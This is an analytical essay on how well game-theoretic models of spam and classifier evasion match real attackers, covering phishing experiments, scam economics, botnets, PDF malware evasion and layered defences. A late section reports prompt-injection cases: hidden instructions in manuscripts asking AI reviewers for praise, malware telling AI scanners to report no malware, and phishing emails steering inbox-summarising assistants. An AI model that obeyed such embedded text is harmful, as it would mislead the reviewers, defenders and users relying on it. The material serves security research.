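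These figures are now old, and the public numbers on phishing tend to describe victims. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, cite FBI data for 2022 that rank phishing first among cybercrimes, with reported losses allegedly up by more than 1,000% since 2018. These data don't show what a phisher earns from one page or spends on making it. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, points out that thieves who have stolen banking passwords must still recruit and manage "mules", people who move the stolen funds, to empty the accounts. He counts a stolen banking password as a failure if the thief can't transfer the money irreversibly.

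A modeller can account for this by multiplying the value of a sale by the chance that a delivered message leads to one. If that chance is the same for every version of the message, the spammer still chooses a disguise by the same kind of comparison as before, but with a much smaller reward. This adjustment is inadequate if the disguise itself changes how people respond.

### The person behind the filter

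Yuan and colleagues tested this with phishing pages. They trained a detector on 30,000 webpages, half of them phishing. In testing, it caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways: adding a row of small images at the bottom, putting typos in the text, making the password box show what the user types, and changing the background image. They kept only the altered pages that the detector failed to flag. They also included 28 pages made by real phishers that had got past a security company's detector in July 2022.

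The researchers recruited 470 people in the United States and split them into two groups of 235. Every participant rated screenshots of 15 pages, each from or imitating a different well-known brand, on a scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate". Seven pages were legitimate, and the other eight were phishing pages that differed between the groups. One group saw eight ordinary phishing pages. The other saw four pages the researchers had altered, one of each kind, and four from real phishers.

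| Phishing page | Share of ratings that identified it |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, unaltered | 51% |
| With typos | 85% |
| With footer images, a visible password or a new background | 50–56% |
| Made by real phishers, past a commercial detector | 63% |

In the regression, typos multiplied the odds of spotting a page by about 5.6. The other three alterations made no statistically significant difference. Of participants' usable explanations for their answers, 69 of 93 on the typo pages mentioned a typo, but only 3 of 89 on the pages with a new background mentioned the background.

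An evasion model with a fixed reward treats all four alterations as equal successes, since each page got past the detector. But in this experiment, a page with typos fooled people 15% of the time and a page with a new background about half the time, so a phisher choosing between them should use the background. Even typos are better than no alteration, because the detector lets through only 2% of ordinary phishing pages. If those fool 49% of people, an unaltered page succeeds about 1% of the time.

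The results fit the models' cost functions less well. Whether a model counts changed letters or measures squared distance, it assigns a low cost to a small change. Yuan's participants noticed a few wrong letters but overlooked a completely different background. A cost function that accurately reflected the victims an attacker loses would have to assign a high cost to the typo and almost no cost to the background, and no measure of how much of the page has changed will do that.

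People spotted the pages by real phishers more often than ordinary phishing pages. The difference is statistically significant, but its cause is unclear because nobody has the unaltered versions of these pages. If the evasive changes caused it, these phishers gave up some victims to get past the detector, which is the trade-off that Dalvi and colleagues described. The phishers may also simply have done sloppier work, and they imitated only eight of the 15 brands.

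The experiment probably overstates how well the public detects phishing. Participants knew they were looking for it, which tends to make people better at finding it, so the researchers treat the detection rates as upper limits. Participants saw only screenshots, without web addresses, and couldn't click on anything. Someone who calls a page legitimate also might not type a password into it. The comparison between typos and backgrounds seems more reliable than any single percentage.

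### Turning possible victims away

In the evasion models, the attacker wants to reach as many people as possible. Herley argues that some scammers do better by putting most people off. His example is the email promising a share of a fortune stuck in West Africa. On a website that catalogues such emails, 51% gave Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% gave some other West African country. By then "Nigerian scam" was so familiar that Google suggested it to anyone who typed in the country's name. The scammers could surely have chosen another location, since they were already making up the rest of the story, including corrupt officials and secret deposit boxes.

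Herley's explanation starts from the scammer's labour. Sending the first email takes almost no work, but everyone who answers needs a long correspondence, sometimes with phone calls. A few of those people will eventually send money. Most will become suspicious and drop out, wasting the scammer's time, and Herley treats them as false positives.

Let d be the share of people who would pay in the end, G the net gain from one of them, and C the cost of corresponding with someone who won't pay. Writing to everyone at length is profitable only if dG is larger than (1 − d)C. If one person in a hundred would pay, G has to be more than 99 times C. A scammer who can't meet that condition needs some way of choosing people. Suppose her email draws replies from a share t of those who would pay and a share f of those who wouldn't. Her expected return per person is

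d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C.

When d is tiny, nearly everyone is in the second group, so even a small f can use up the profit. Attackers can't see who is gullible, but an absurd story gets gullible people to select themselves.

In an invented example, a plausible scam email draws 1,000 replies, 10 of them from people who will pay. Each payer is worth $2,000, and each correspondence with someone who doesn't pay costs $20, so the scammer makes 10 × 2,000 − 990 × 20 = $200. An outlandish email draws 100 replies, 8 of them from payers. The scammer loses two victims but makes 8 × 2,000 − 92 × 20 = $14,160.

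Herley shows that this caution grows quickly as victims become rarer. In one of his examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer can tell a likely payer from an unlikely one 90% of the time. If one person in ten would pay, she profits most by pursuing 82% of those who would. If only one in a hundred would pay, she should pursue 34% of them, and the number she defrauds falls by a factor of about 24.

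The word "Nigeria" is so typical of scams that it will raise a message's score in a naive Bayes filter, and it is easy to delete. The spammer in Dalvi and colleagues' model would remove it early on. The scammer Herley describes may want to keep it and accept that the filter stops more of her mail, because the word saves her work later.

The argument is ingenious, but the evidence for it is thin. Herley had no figures for any scammer's earnings or hours, and his paper doesn't compare the results of sending two versions of an email. The catalogue contains only emails that somebody recognised as scams, so it may well omit subtler ones that mention Switzerland. Scammers may also copy one another. flyingpenguin's blog reply, *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, calls the premise a tautology and objects that victims often stay confident despite warnings from friends, family and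 banks. That objection weakens the picture of victims as people who never got good advice. It does less to weaken the arithmetic, which requires only that some people pay and most don't, and that the wording changes who replies.

### Carrying on after detection

The other loss for attackers in these models is detection. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* assigns the attacker a fixed penalty for being detected. The Storm data include some measurements of how detection affected a spam operation.

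Kanich and colleagues compared Storm's machines with a public blacklist of computers known to send spam. Of the 40,864 machines that reported on their deliveries, 81% appeared on the list at some point. Most of these were on it before the researchers saw them receive any orders to send spam, and the others typically appeared within an hour and a half. Storm's operators kept using the listed machines anyway, and the pharmacy campaign went on for weeks.

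At most of the domains the researchers examined, a smaller share of a machine's messages got through after it was blacklisted. But many domains apparently ignored the blacklist, and many small ones seemed to have no effective protection at all. The researchers also estimated that Storm's infection campaigns could recruit between 3,500 and 8,500 new machines a day. The penalty for detection was therefore the loss of some deliveries from a machine that the operators could soon replace, and its size depended on how many mail providers acted on the blacklist.

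Most of the people who clicked through to the pharmacy website did so within a day of the spam going out, though a tenth took between a week and a month. A site removed after 24 hours would therefore have kept most of its visitors. How much the attacker loses from a removal depends on when it happens, and a payoff with one fixed reward and one fixed penalty can't represent that. Such a payoff would be a reasonable simplification for a shop that always lost its site after about the same number of days.

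### Different goals and the cost of labour

Storm's operators wanted both to sell drugs and to recruit new machines. Machines that couldn't send mail could still join attacks that flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. The infection campaigns succeeded about fifty times as often per email as the pharmacy campaign, but the value of a new machine can't be compared with that of a $100 order without knowing what the machine will be used for.

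Other spammers buy shares in a little-traded company, send emails praising it, and sell once the price has risen, so they don't need customers. The sender may also be working for somebody else, since criminal organisations often rent the botnets that send their spam (Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, 2011, *The Underground Economy of Spam*). A botnet owner who charges by the million messages has little reason to care about the client's goal of selling pills.

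Models of attackers who aren't after money would need different payoffs again. Someone who wants to knock out a mail server gains from the volume of messages, including those the filter blocks. A political campaigner might refuse to change a slogan that sets off the filter, because the message exists to spread that slogan. The standard payoff best fits attackers motivated by curiosity, because someone who only wants to know whether she can beat the filter gets her whole reward from a misclassified message.

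Most of the others must spend money and effort on several things, of which evasion is only one. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that real attackers have broader objectives than fooling a model and will pursue them in whatever way takes the least money and effort. They surveyed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Researchers usually measure how demanding an attack is by the number of queries, or test items, that the attacker submits to the classifier. Only three of the papers gave a cost in money, and that covered only expenses. None measured human effort, although in an evasion contest that Apruzzese and his colleagues examined, the team that used the fewest queries took the longest to submit its solution.

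Real spammers' labour costs also work differently from the editing costs in the models. Dalvi and colleagues assigned a cost to every changed word in every message. Storm's operators wrote templates and word lists, and the infected machines filled them in automatically so that each email differed. Once someone had done the programming, varying another million messages cost almost nothing. If a delivered message is worth a three-hundredth of a cent, and the 20-to-1 ratio between the value of delivery and the cost of changing a word is right, changing a word must cost about a six-thousandth of a cent. A program might work at that price, but no one could edit by hand for so little.

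Scammers who deal with victims personally can't spread their work over as many targets, and they can run out of money. Herley gives the example of an attack that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand. An attacker who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of spending it all before finding a victim, however large the prize. That attacker may sensibly prefer a smaller, steadier income to the strategy with the highest average return.

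### Can a payoff cover all of this?

Modellers have a good general reply, which is that game theory assumes only that players rank outcomes, and gambles between outcomes, consistently. They needn't be greedy. A modeller can give an activist a payoff for spreading her slogan and a cautious scammer a payoff that falls steeply as her savings run out. Different attackers can have different payoffs in the same game, as they do in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*. Herley's paper supports this reply, since behaviour that had looked stupid looked profitable once he included the cost of correspondence.

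That deals with the complaint that real attackers are too strange or too varied for game theory, but it doesn't show that the payoffs in any particular model are right. A suitable payoff could exist and still be very different from the formula that Brückner and his co-authors used.

Herley also chose the payoff in his model after seeing the scammers' emails. Only separate evidence about how many hours scammers work and how much money they take in would show whether his explanation is true or merely fits the emails. Such evidence exists for Storm's pharmacy campaign, but it covers just 28 sales.

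A more accurate payoff can also turn a zero-sum game into one that isn't. Suppose that template A from the first section still brings in 10 but now requires correspondence that lowers the spammer's payoff by 8. A is then worth only 2 to her, while B is still worth 5. The people who fall for A lose as much as before, so the operator's losses remain 10 and 5. The game is no longer zero-sum because the spammer's labour reduces her payoff without reducing the operator's losses.

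If the operator checks for A two thirds of the time, as before, the spammer now sends only B, and the operator still loses 10/3. Suppose he instead commits to checking for A only 30% of the time. The spammer then expects 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 from A and 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 from B, so she still chooses B, but the operator's loss drops to 1.5. The model's payoffs can include the spammer's correspondence, but to make this saving the operator has to know that the correspondence lowers her payoff from A by about 8.

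Predicting an attacker's reply also requires that the attacker's goals stay the same long enough for the prediction to be useful. One spammer may want the same thing for years. A rented botnet can have a new client next week, with a different product and different consequences if caught, while the filter's operator still sees the same machines sending the mail.

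## Which moves real attackers have

The list of moves is the hardest part of a model to check or work around. A spammer, unlike a board game player, can make moves that aren't on the list, and a move that nobody has thought of is missing from the model and often from the records of past attacks too. By contrast, a modeller who isn't sure who moves first can solve the game both ways, and one who isn't sure about payoffs can look for evidence of what attackers earn.

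A move missing from the model can do damage even if it looks weak. The first section gave the spammer an extra template, C, worth 8, for which the filter had no check. Suppose instead that C is worth only 4, less than either A or B. The filter checks for A two thirds of the time, so the spammer expects 10/3, or about 3.33, per message from either A or B. Every copy of C arrives, so she earns 4 from it and stops sending the others. The operator then loses 4 per message, more than the maximum expected loss of 3.33 he had calculated by minimax. He can't fix this by changing the probabilities, because neither check stops C.

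A modeller listing the most dangerous templates might well have left C out, since it would be the least valuable of the three without a filter. C becomes the spammer's best choice because the filter makes A and B less profitable. Any unlisted template worth more than 3.33 would have the same effect.

If the operator discovers C and builds a check for it, he can still run only one check per message. His best mix is then to check for A with probability 7/11, B with 3/11 and C with 1/11, which gives an expected loss of 40/11, or about 3.64. Discovering C lowers his expected loss by 0.36 per message, but the loss stays above the original guarantee because he has one more template to watch for.

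### How freely attackers can choose

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked what attackers are free to submit to real systems. They criticised a large body of research, mostly on image classifiers, in which the attacker starts from a randomly chosen item and can change it only slightly. They distinguished five kinds of permitted input.

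| Permitted input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given item, altered so that nobody can tell it from the original | No compelling case found |
| Content-preserving change | A given item, altered in any way that keeps its content | Pirated stream of a boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks to a person like a real input | Disguise worn past a face-recognition camera and guards |
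| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries what the attacker needs to deliver | Spam, malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

In the streaming case, a pirate shows a pay-per-view boxing match to people who haven't paid for it. An automated system compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast and can shut down any that match. The pirate has to keep the fight watchable, but he doesn't have to hide that he has altered the picture. His viewers want to see the fight, so they will put up with a cropped image, a wide border or a film of somebody's television screen. Gilmer and his co-authors point out that pirates already do this, often with large and obvious changes. A cost function that rises with the size of the change would heavily penalize those disguises.

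How much a visible change hurts the attacker therefore depends on who sees it. The pirate's viewers help him, while the guards in the face-recognition example are looking for anyone who seems disguised. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, the typos put phishing victims off, but the new backgrounds did not.

In 2018, Gilmer and his co-authors searched for a real product or service that an attacker could defeat only with an indistinguishable change. They found only cases where a less noticeable change would help, for example by letting the attack go undetected for longer. In those cases, an attacker who can't find an indistinguishable change can still try a visible one or start from a different item. Gilmer and his co-authors call their examples sketches that don't reflect a full understanding of each threat.

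Gilmer and colleagues exempted some earlier work on spam and malware from their criticism, but part of the criticism applies to the games that start from an original message. Real spammers can also write something new, as long as it carries the advertisement. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of image spam, whose makers built pictures from scratch to get past filters. The list of items in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* suits spam better in this respect, although somebody still has to write the list.

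An attacker can submit unaltered items and hope that the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and his co-authors call the test set attack. It works eventually against any classifier that makes mistakes. Many of the defences they reviewed raised the error rate on unaltered items, which makes this attack easier. An attacker may also be able to ignore the classifier. Knocking over a stop sign takes no expertise and hides it from any classifier, though researchers often justify work on small changes with the example of a stop sign subtly altered to confuse a self-driving car.

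Gilmer and his co-authors also tested a strong defence against attacks that its rules did not allow. They chose a classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had managed to break under those rules, which let the attacker change each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they changed the background without limit but left the digit legible, the classifier failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, after a median of six attempts, and required no knowledge of the classifier.

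### Changing the numbers or changing the file

The background attack produced real images, but a feature-space attack, like the one in Brückner and Scheffer's game, may produce feature values that no actual item could have. A realizable attack changes the actual file, page or message and keeps it working. Feature-space attacks are much easier to compute, so most methods for making classifiers robust rely on them. In *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) tested whether training on feature-space attacks also protects against realizable ones.

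They studied malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of objects, some of which can contain scripts, that refer to one another in a tree-like structure. Two of the four detectors they used, SL2013 and Hidost, examine this structure. Each feature records whether the file has an object at a particular place in the tree. SL2013 has 6,087 features, and Hidost, a later version, merges similar ones and has 961. The other two detectors are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 features of the file's content and metadata, such as its size and how many times certain keywords occur. PDFRate-R uses the measured values, while PDFRate-B records only whether each value is zero.

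The main realizable attack was EvadeML, a program that randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious PDF. It runs each new version in a sandbox, an isolated environment that shows whether the file still does harm, and gets a score from the detector. It then alters the most promising versions, for up to 20 rounds. The feature-space attack changed feature values instead of files. It searched for values that gave a low score, with a penalty for squared distance from the original, much like the sender's cost in Brückner and Scheffer's game.

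The researchers strengthened each detector by repeatedly attacking it, adding the resulting disguises to its training data and retraining it. They then ran EvadeML on 100 malicious files held out for testing. The table gives the share of these files for which EvadeML found no working disguise.

| Detector | Original | Trained on EvadeML | Trained on feature-space attacks | Feature-space training with conserved features |
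|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 (structure) | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost (structure) | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate-R (content) | 2% | 96% | 100% | Not applicable |
| PDFRate-B (content) | 100% | Not needed | 100% | 100% |

Training on feature-space attacks worked very well for PDFRate-R, but it protected both structure-based detectors much less than training on EvadeML itself did. EvadeML still got 38 of the 100 files past SL2013, compared with 4 after training on EvadeML. Surprisingly, PDFRate-B stopped EvadeML every time without any extra training, so ignoring the size of each value worked as well there as any model of the attacker.

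The feature-space model misrepresents the attacker's moves in two ways. A real attacker can fill a file with harmless objects with almost no effort, but this changes many features, so the squared-distance penalty is large. The modelled attacker can also remove the script that does the harm, which may change only one feature but means the file is no longer malicious.

Tong and colleagues dealt with impossible changes of this kind by identifying features they call conserved. Changing any one of these by itself breaks the file's malicious function. One example is whether the file contains a script that runs when someone opens it. An automatic procedure found eight conserved features in SL2013, seven in Hidost and four in PDFRate-B. They defined conserved features only for yes-or-no features, so the idea doesn't apply to PDFRate-R. They then repeated the feature-space training but didn't let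 the modelled attacker change the conserved features. SL2013's result rose from 62% to 87% and Hidost's from 70% to 100%.

Keeping these features fixed also improved detection on ordinary files. Unrestricted training had made the detectors miss more malware when set to raise very few false alarms, and the restriction undid much of this damage. A likely reason is that the unrestricted attacker had produced "malicious" examples with nothing malicious left in them, which taught the detectors to flag harmless files.

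Conserved features are hard to find by looking at which features best separate malicious files from harmless ones. When a standard statistical method reduced SL2013 to eight features, only three were conserved. Other features may be common in malware only because attackers are lazy. For example, they may leave the file's author field empty, though they could easily start filling it in.

An expert would most obviously fix only the features that involve JavaScript, the language of the embedded scripts. This raised SL2013 to 100% but gave Hidost only 53%, worse than with no fixed features. A detector also can't rely on conserved features alone. A version of SL2013 that used only its eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but when the researchers set it to flag 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of ordinary malware.

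The researchers then tried five more attacks, and several evaded the detectors trained on EvadeML, which had looked like the safest training choice. One was MalGAN, which uses neural networks to choose harmless features to add to malicious files. It had a 100% success rate against most of the EvadeML-trained detectors it faced and never succeeded against those trained on feature-space attacks with conserved features fixed. An improved version of an older attack that makes malware resemble chosen harmless files also evaded PDFRate-R most of the time after EvadeML training, but not after feature-space training.

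The researchers designed another attack to get around PDFRate's conserved features by exploiting a flaw in how it reads files. A detector that used only those features caught none of the attacks. PDFRate-R caught 30% after training on EvadeML and 100% after feature-space training. PDFRate-B caught 98% after feature-space training with conserved features fixed.

The Reverse Mimicry attack starts with a harmless PDF and adds malicious code to it. Some of its files had scripts in places for which SL2013 and Hidost have no feature, so, as with template C, the detectors weren't measuring what the attacker had changed. The attack defeated most of the detectors trained on EvadeML. Feature-space training with conserved features did better but didn't solve the problem, and Tong and his co-authors suggest that structure-based detectors may be inherently difficult to protect.

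These results are more favourable to abstract models than one would expect from the complaint that they allow impossible moves. EvadeML makes only changes that leave a real file working, but training on it protected the detectors mainly against EvadeML itself. Training on the feature-space attacker, which makes many impossible changes, protected them against a wider range of attacks once a few features were held fixed. It can therefore be worth including some unrealistic moves in training if they make the list of moves broader.

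The experiments cover only one file format, one family of classifiers and one method of training. With 100 test files, the difference between 96% and 100% is four files. Researchers also wrote all six attacks, and they never turned MalGAN's disguises into actual PDFs. A realizable attack is one that somebody could carry out, but criminals may never have used it.

### The rest of the system

In all of these experiments the attacker faces a single classifier that labels each item. Apruzzese and colleagues, one of whom worked at Facebook's parent company, Meta, explain that Facebook's spam defences work differently. In their example, a spammer who wants to post a pornographic image with a link has to get the post through four layers.

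The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, and blocks anyone who sends test items in quick succession. The access layer checks whether the account obtained its permission to post legitimately, since most abuse comes from fake or stolen accounts. The activity layer compares the account's behaviour with that of normal users, including how it interacts with other people and how fast it acts. The application layer then examines the content, for example with a classifier trained to recognise nudity. Most research papers study this layer, which Facebook treats as the last line of defence.

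A separate layer handles the response to a suspicious post. It may ban the user, remove the post, require a CAPTCHA or wait. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer caught her, and the same post may get different responses on different occasions. The layers also share information, so an account that looks slightly suspicious may be allowed to post less often even if nothing blocks it.

Under this arrangement, attackers can't use some moves that the models allow, such as sending thousands of trial messages to find the filter's boundary. They can benefit from other moves that the models leave out, such as stealing an established account, posting more slowly or opening a fake advertiser account, none of which changes the wording of the message.

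Attackers can succeed even when the classifier is right. Apruzzese and his co-authors cite an experiment in which researchers tampered with an image so that preprocessing software turned it into a picture of something else before it reached an object classifier. The classifier correctly labelled the picture it received. In a model where the attacker wins only through a classification error, this attack would count as a failure.

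Defenders' actions can also lead attackers to adopt new moves. Facebook's *my first year fighting spam* (2012) describes spammers who tricked people into running harmful code in their own browsers. After the company blocked most of this, the spammers switched to malicious browser extensions. The engineer who wrote the post reasonably saw the switch as a sign that the block was working, but in a model that included only the earlier trick, the block would have looked like a complete success. Template C is a similar case, because the spammer has no reason to send it until the filter reduces her income from A and B.

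*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers who study the classifier alone assume attackers have too much knowledge and access. It examines a published attack on a detector of improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who knows how the detector works and can see much of the hospital's access log. The log has about 82,500 entries in an average week, and a doctor seeing 20 patients a day would know roughly 140 of them. Eykholt and colleagues conclude that the attack would need help from technical staff, who could bypass the detector altogether.

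They also note that the models leave out defenders' moves. All 31 defences against evasion in an IBM software library work by changing the model or filtering its inputs. A real operator can also watch for suspicious probing, and the designers of a voice assistant can make it announce every command it receives. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already reported that defences built into the classifier hadn't substantially improved security in practice, because real systems often violate the assumptions behind those defences. An incomplete model can therefore overestimate the damage as well as underestimate it. In the two-template game, the operator might lose much less than 10/3 per message if he could also close the spammer's account.

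### Instructions hidden in the text

Since 2025, people have been caught using prompt injection, a move that would have made no sense against the spam filters of 2004. They write a document that includes instructions to the large language model that will read it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, receive both their instructions and the material they are assessing as text, and they can't reliably tell the two apart.

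Academic papers provided an early documented case. In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers, invisible to human readers, in manuscripts they had posted online. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 of these manuscripts, all on arXiv, a site for papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed. In ten manuscripts the instructions were to write a positive review, in three to recommend accepting the paper, and in two to do both. The other three had a detailed outline of the review, including which strengths to praise and which trivial weaknesses to mention.

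One author planned to withdraw the paper. Another defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. Lin rejects that defence because someone setting a trap would have no reason to ask for praise. He also notes that many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another. He regards 18 as a minimum, since authors could have put instructions in the version submitted for review and removed them before posting the paper publicly.

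It is less clear whether the instructions worked. Lin cites research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in his own tests hidden instructions made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for criticism. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested an instruction found in real manuscripts on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was widely used at the time. The reviews still included negative points despite the instruction to leave them out, and the papers got high ratings even without the hidden text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) reports that some AI reviewers remain highly vulnerable while others are much more resistant. It also describes studies in which rewording an abstract without changing its meaning raised the score, so authors may not need hidden text to get a better review.

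In the small game, if the filter stops some copies of C, the spammer will prefer C to A and B only if more than five sixths of the copies get through, because 4 × 5/6 = 10/3. But the spammer sends C instead of the other templates, whereas an author can add hidden text to a paper she was going to submit anyway. Even a small chance of success may make this worthwhile, unless she is likely to be caught and punished.

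An author seeking acceptance is in much the same position as the applicants in strategic classification, though peer review isn't a test for malicious items. Similar tricks have spread to other decisions. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* (2026) mentions a study of 196,682 résumés that found hidden instructions in about 1% of them. It also describes a man in Connecticut who hid instructions to AI systems in a court filing in July 2026 and was later sanctioned.

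Malware and email are closer to the original problem. According to IT Brew's *Threat actors tailor prompt-injection tricks—not for humans, but AI*, the security company Check Point reported in June 2025 on malware containing text that told AI security tools to say they had found no malware. The attackers were trying to dictate the tools' answer, a move unavailable to Dalvi's spammer, who could change only the evidence the filter used.

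Some attacks on AI filters use older moves. IT Brew also reports that in 2026 the email security company Sublime Security found phishing emails stuffed with hidden harmless text, such as a sportswear newsletter or an entire romance novel. Dalvi and colleagues had already listed adding innocent words as a move in 2004. Their penalty per word or letter doesn't fit this case, because hiding a novel takes the phisher almost no effort and doesn't distract the victim. Sublime's engineer saw a few dozen cases in one week but said, "We did not see it work."

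Senders in a much larger campaign put invisible characters inside financial words so that filters searching for those words wouldn't recognise them. Earlier spammers misspelled words for the same reason, but in this campaign recipients saw the correct spelling. The Indian Express' *What is ASCII smuggling* (2026) reports that Microsoft's detections of such characters jumped in February 2026 from about 21,000 a day to more than 1.3 million, then to 2.5 million within four days, before falling sharply in mid-May. The figures count messages that Microsoft detected, so they don't show how many got through. The characters were best known for hiding instructions to AI systems, but ITPro's *Cyber criminals are adapting ASCII smuggling for mass phishing campaigns* explains that Microsoft found no such instructions in the messages it sampled.

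Some attackers hide instructions in an email for software that reads it after it has passed the filter. In October 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* described a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The emails contained an ordinary lure for the recipient and hidden text for any AI assistant that summarised the inbox. An assistant that followed the hidden text would present the email as legitimate or urgent. Barracuda didn't say how widespread the campaign was. Models that stop at delivery leave out this kind of attack, because it targets an assistant that helps the recipient decide what to open after the email arrives.

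Letting the spammer send any text would make the list of moves complete, since hidden instructions are also text, but it would make the guarantee almost useless. Any filter that makes mistakes will pass some harmful message, and a spammer with unlimited choice could send that message every time. In the small game, a guarantee that covers every possible unlisted template worth up to 10 can only limit the operator's loss to 10 per message, and the loss would be no greater without a filter.

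To get a better guarantee, the modeller has to rule out some of the attacker's moves. The safest to exclude are changes that would break the attack, which is the reasoning behind Tong and colleagues' conserved features. Even this exclusion can fail, since their attack on PDFRate made it misread those features while the files stayed malicious.

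## What real attackers know and how they choose

In most of the models, the attacker plays a best response to the filter as she understands it. To do this, she must know enough about the filter to work out what she would gain from each move, and then choose the move that gains her the most. Real attackers may lack that knowledge, or may have it and still choose a worse move.

Suppose the filter in the two-template game checks for template A four times in five. Template A then earns the spammer 2 per message on average and template B earns 4, so her best response is B. One spammer believes the filter checks for each template half the time, which would make A worth 5 and B worth 2.5, so she sends A. Another knows the true probabilities but sends A out of habit. The operator sees the same messages from both. But if somebody publishes the filter's probabilities, only the first spammer will switch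 to B.

### An email filter and 265 people

In *Behavioral Experiments in Email Filter Evasion*, Ke, Li and Vorobeychik (2016) objected that the models of spammers weren't based on observations of spammers. They couldn't recruit enough real spammers to study, so they hired 265 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay.

Each task started with one of ten spam or phishing emails. The subject had 20 attempts at rewriting it, the first five for practice, and learned after each attempt whether the filter had blocked the new version. A blocked email scored zero, while one that got through scored up to 100, with the score falling exponentially as the email's distance from the original increased. Subjects earned $1 for the task plus 4 cents for every point of their best score, so they faced the same trade-off as the attacker in the evasion models,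 who wants to get past the filter while changing as little as possible.

The filter used naive Bayes on 500 words and classified about 91% of test emails correctly. The researchers didn't tell subjects how it worked or how they measured distance. In some tasks, every change to one of the filter's words counted, while in others, replacing a word with a synonym or changing one or two of its letters didn't count. In some tasks, chosen at random, the researchers also made the filter noisy by having it reverse each decision with a probability of 10%.

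The steady filter blocked 77% of the submissions and the noisy one blocked 82%. If the 82% counts the decisions the subjects saw, it understates how badly they did against the noisy filter. A filter that reverses a tenth of its decisions blocks 82% of submissions if it would have blocked 90% without the reversals, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. In that case, 10% of submissions fooled the classifier in the noisy filter, compared with 23% in the steady one.

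The reversals seem to have misled people. Most submissions deserved to be blocked, so most reversals let a bad attempt through, and a subject who built on that attempt was starting from a message the filter still classified as spam. In Ke and colleagues' regression, the odds that the filter would block a submission were more than 20 times as high if the previous result had been reversed. Each reversal also multiplied the odds of failure on every later attempt by about 1.5.

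A mail provider could hardly use this defence unchanged, because a filter that reverses one decision in ten also blocks about a tenth of the legitimate mail it would have delivered. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that noise reduces accuracy and recommend only a small amount. But their result shows that an attacker has to learn about the filter from its decisions and can learn the wrong thing, which the full-knowledge models leave out.

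A best response requires both passing the filter and staying close to the original email. With practice, subjects got better at the first but showed little sign of getting better at the second, since the scores of the emails that got through didn't clearly improve.

Their edits also differed from those of the simulated spammers. One of Dalvi and colleagues' spammers replaced words with synonyms, but synonyms made up less than 3% of the subjects' edits. Changes of one or two letters made up more than 45%. Some of these were accidental, because many English words are only a letter or two apart, but over 22% of the two-letter changes produced something that isn't in the dictionary, so people were misspelling words on purpose, as the early spammers did. Nobody had to buy anything from these emails, so typos didn't lose the subjects any customers.

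Subjects also spent longer on an attempt, and did better, when their score had just improved. They spent less time after several blocked emails in a row, even though that was when they most needed a new idea. An optimising attacker would have no reason to behave this way.

Ke and colleagues also found that emails were harder to disguise when the filter used a larger share of their words. In the regression, an increase of ten percentage points in that share was associated with roughly double the odds of being blocked. Engineers often shorten a filter's word list to keep the classifier simple, but Ke and colleagues advise against cutting it too far. The finding depends on differences between only ten emails, which may have differed in other ways too.

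### A model of how the subjects edited

Ke and colleagues then built a statistical model of their subjects. For each of the filter's 500 words, it predicts whether the subject will add or drop that word in the next submission. The prediction uses the previous two submissions, the score, whether the filter blocked them, and some facts about the subject. When the model predicts that the subject will drop a word, it then predicts whether the subject will substitute another. Ke and colleagues didn't assume that subjects were trying to maximise anything.

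The model's predictions were right more than 97% of the time on held-back data, but high accuracy was easy to reach. Subjects made about 48 edits per submission, so even if every edit had involved one of the 500 words, a model that always predicted "no change" would have been right about 90% of the time. Ke and colleagues considered accuracy an insufficient test, so they also checked whether simulated subjects would reproduce the results of the experiment. The table gives average scores, where each email can score from 10 to 100.

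| Filter | Substitutions | Real subjects | Simulated subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Count as changes | 24.0 | 28.6 |
| Steady | Free | 30.1 | 31.6 |
| Noisy | Count as changes | 20.0 | 20.5 |
| Noisy | Free | 20.6 | 21.1 |

The simulation reproduces both the effect of noise and the odd result that free substitutions helped people against the steady filter but hardly helped against the noisy one. It evades the steady filter somewhat better than the subjects did. Because the researchers fitted the model to these same subjects, the match shows that it summarises the experiment well. A new group of people or a different filter would be a harder test.

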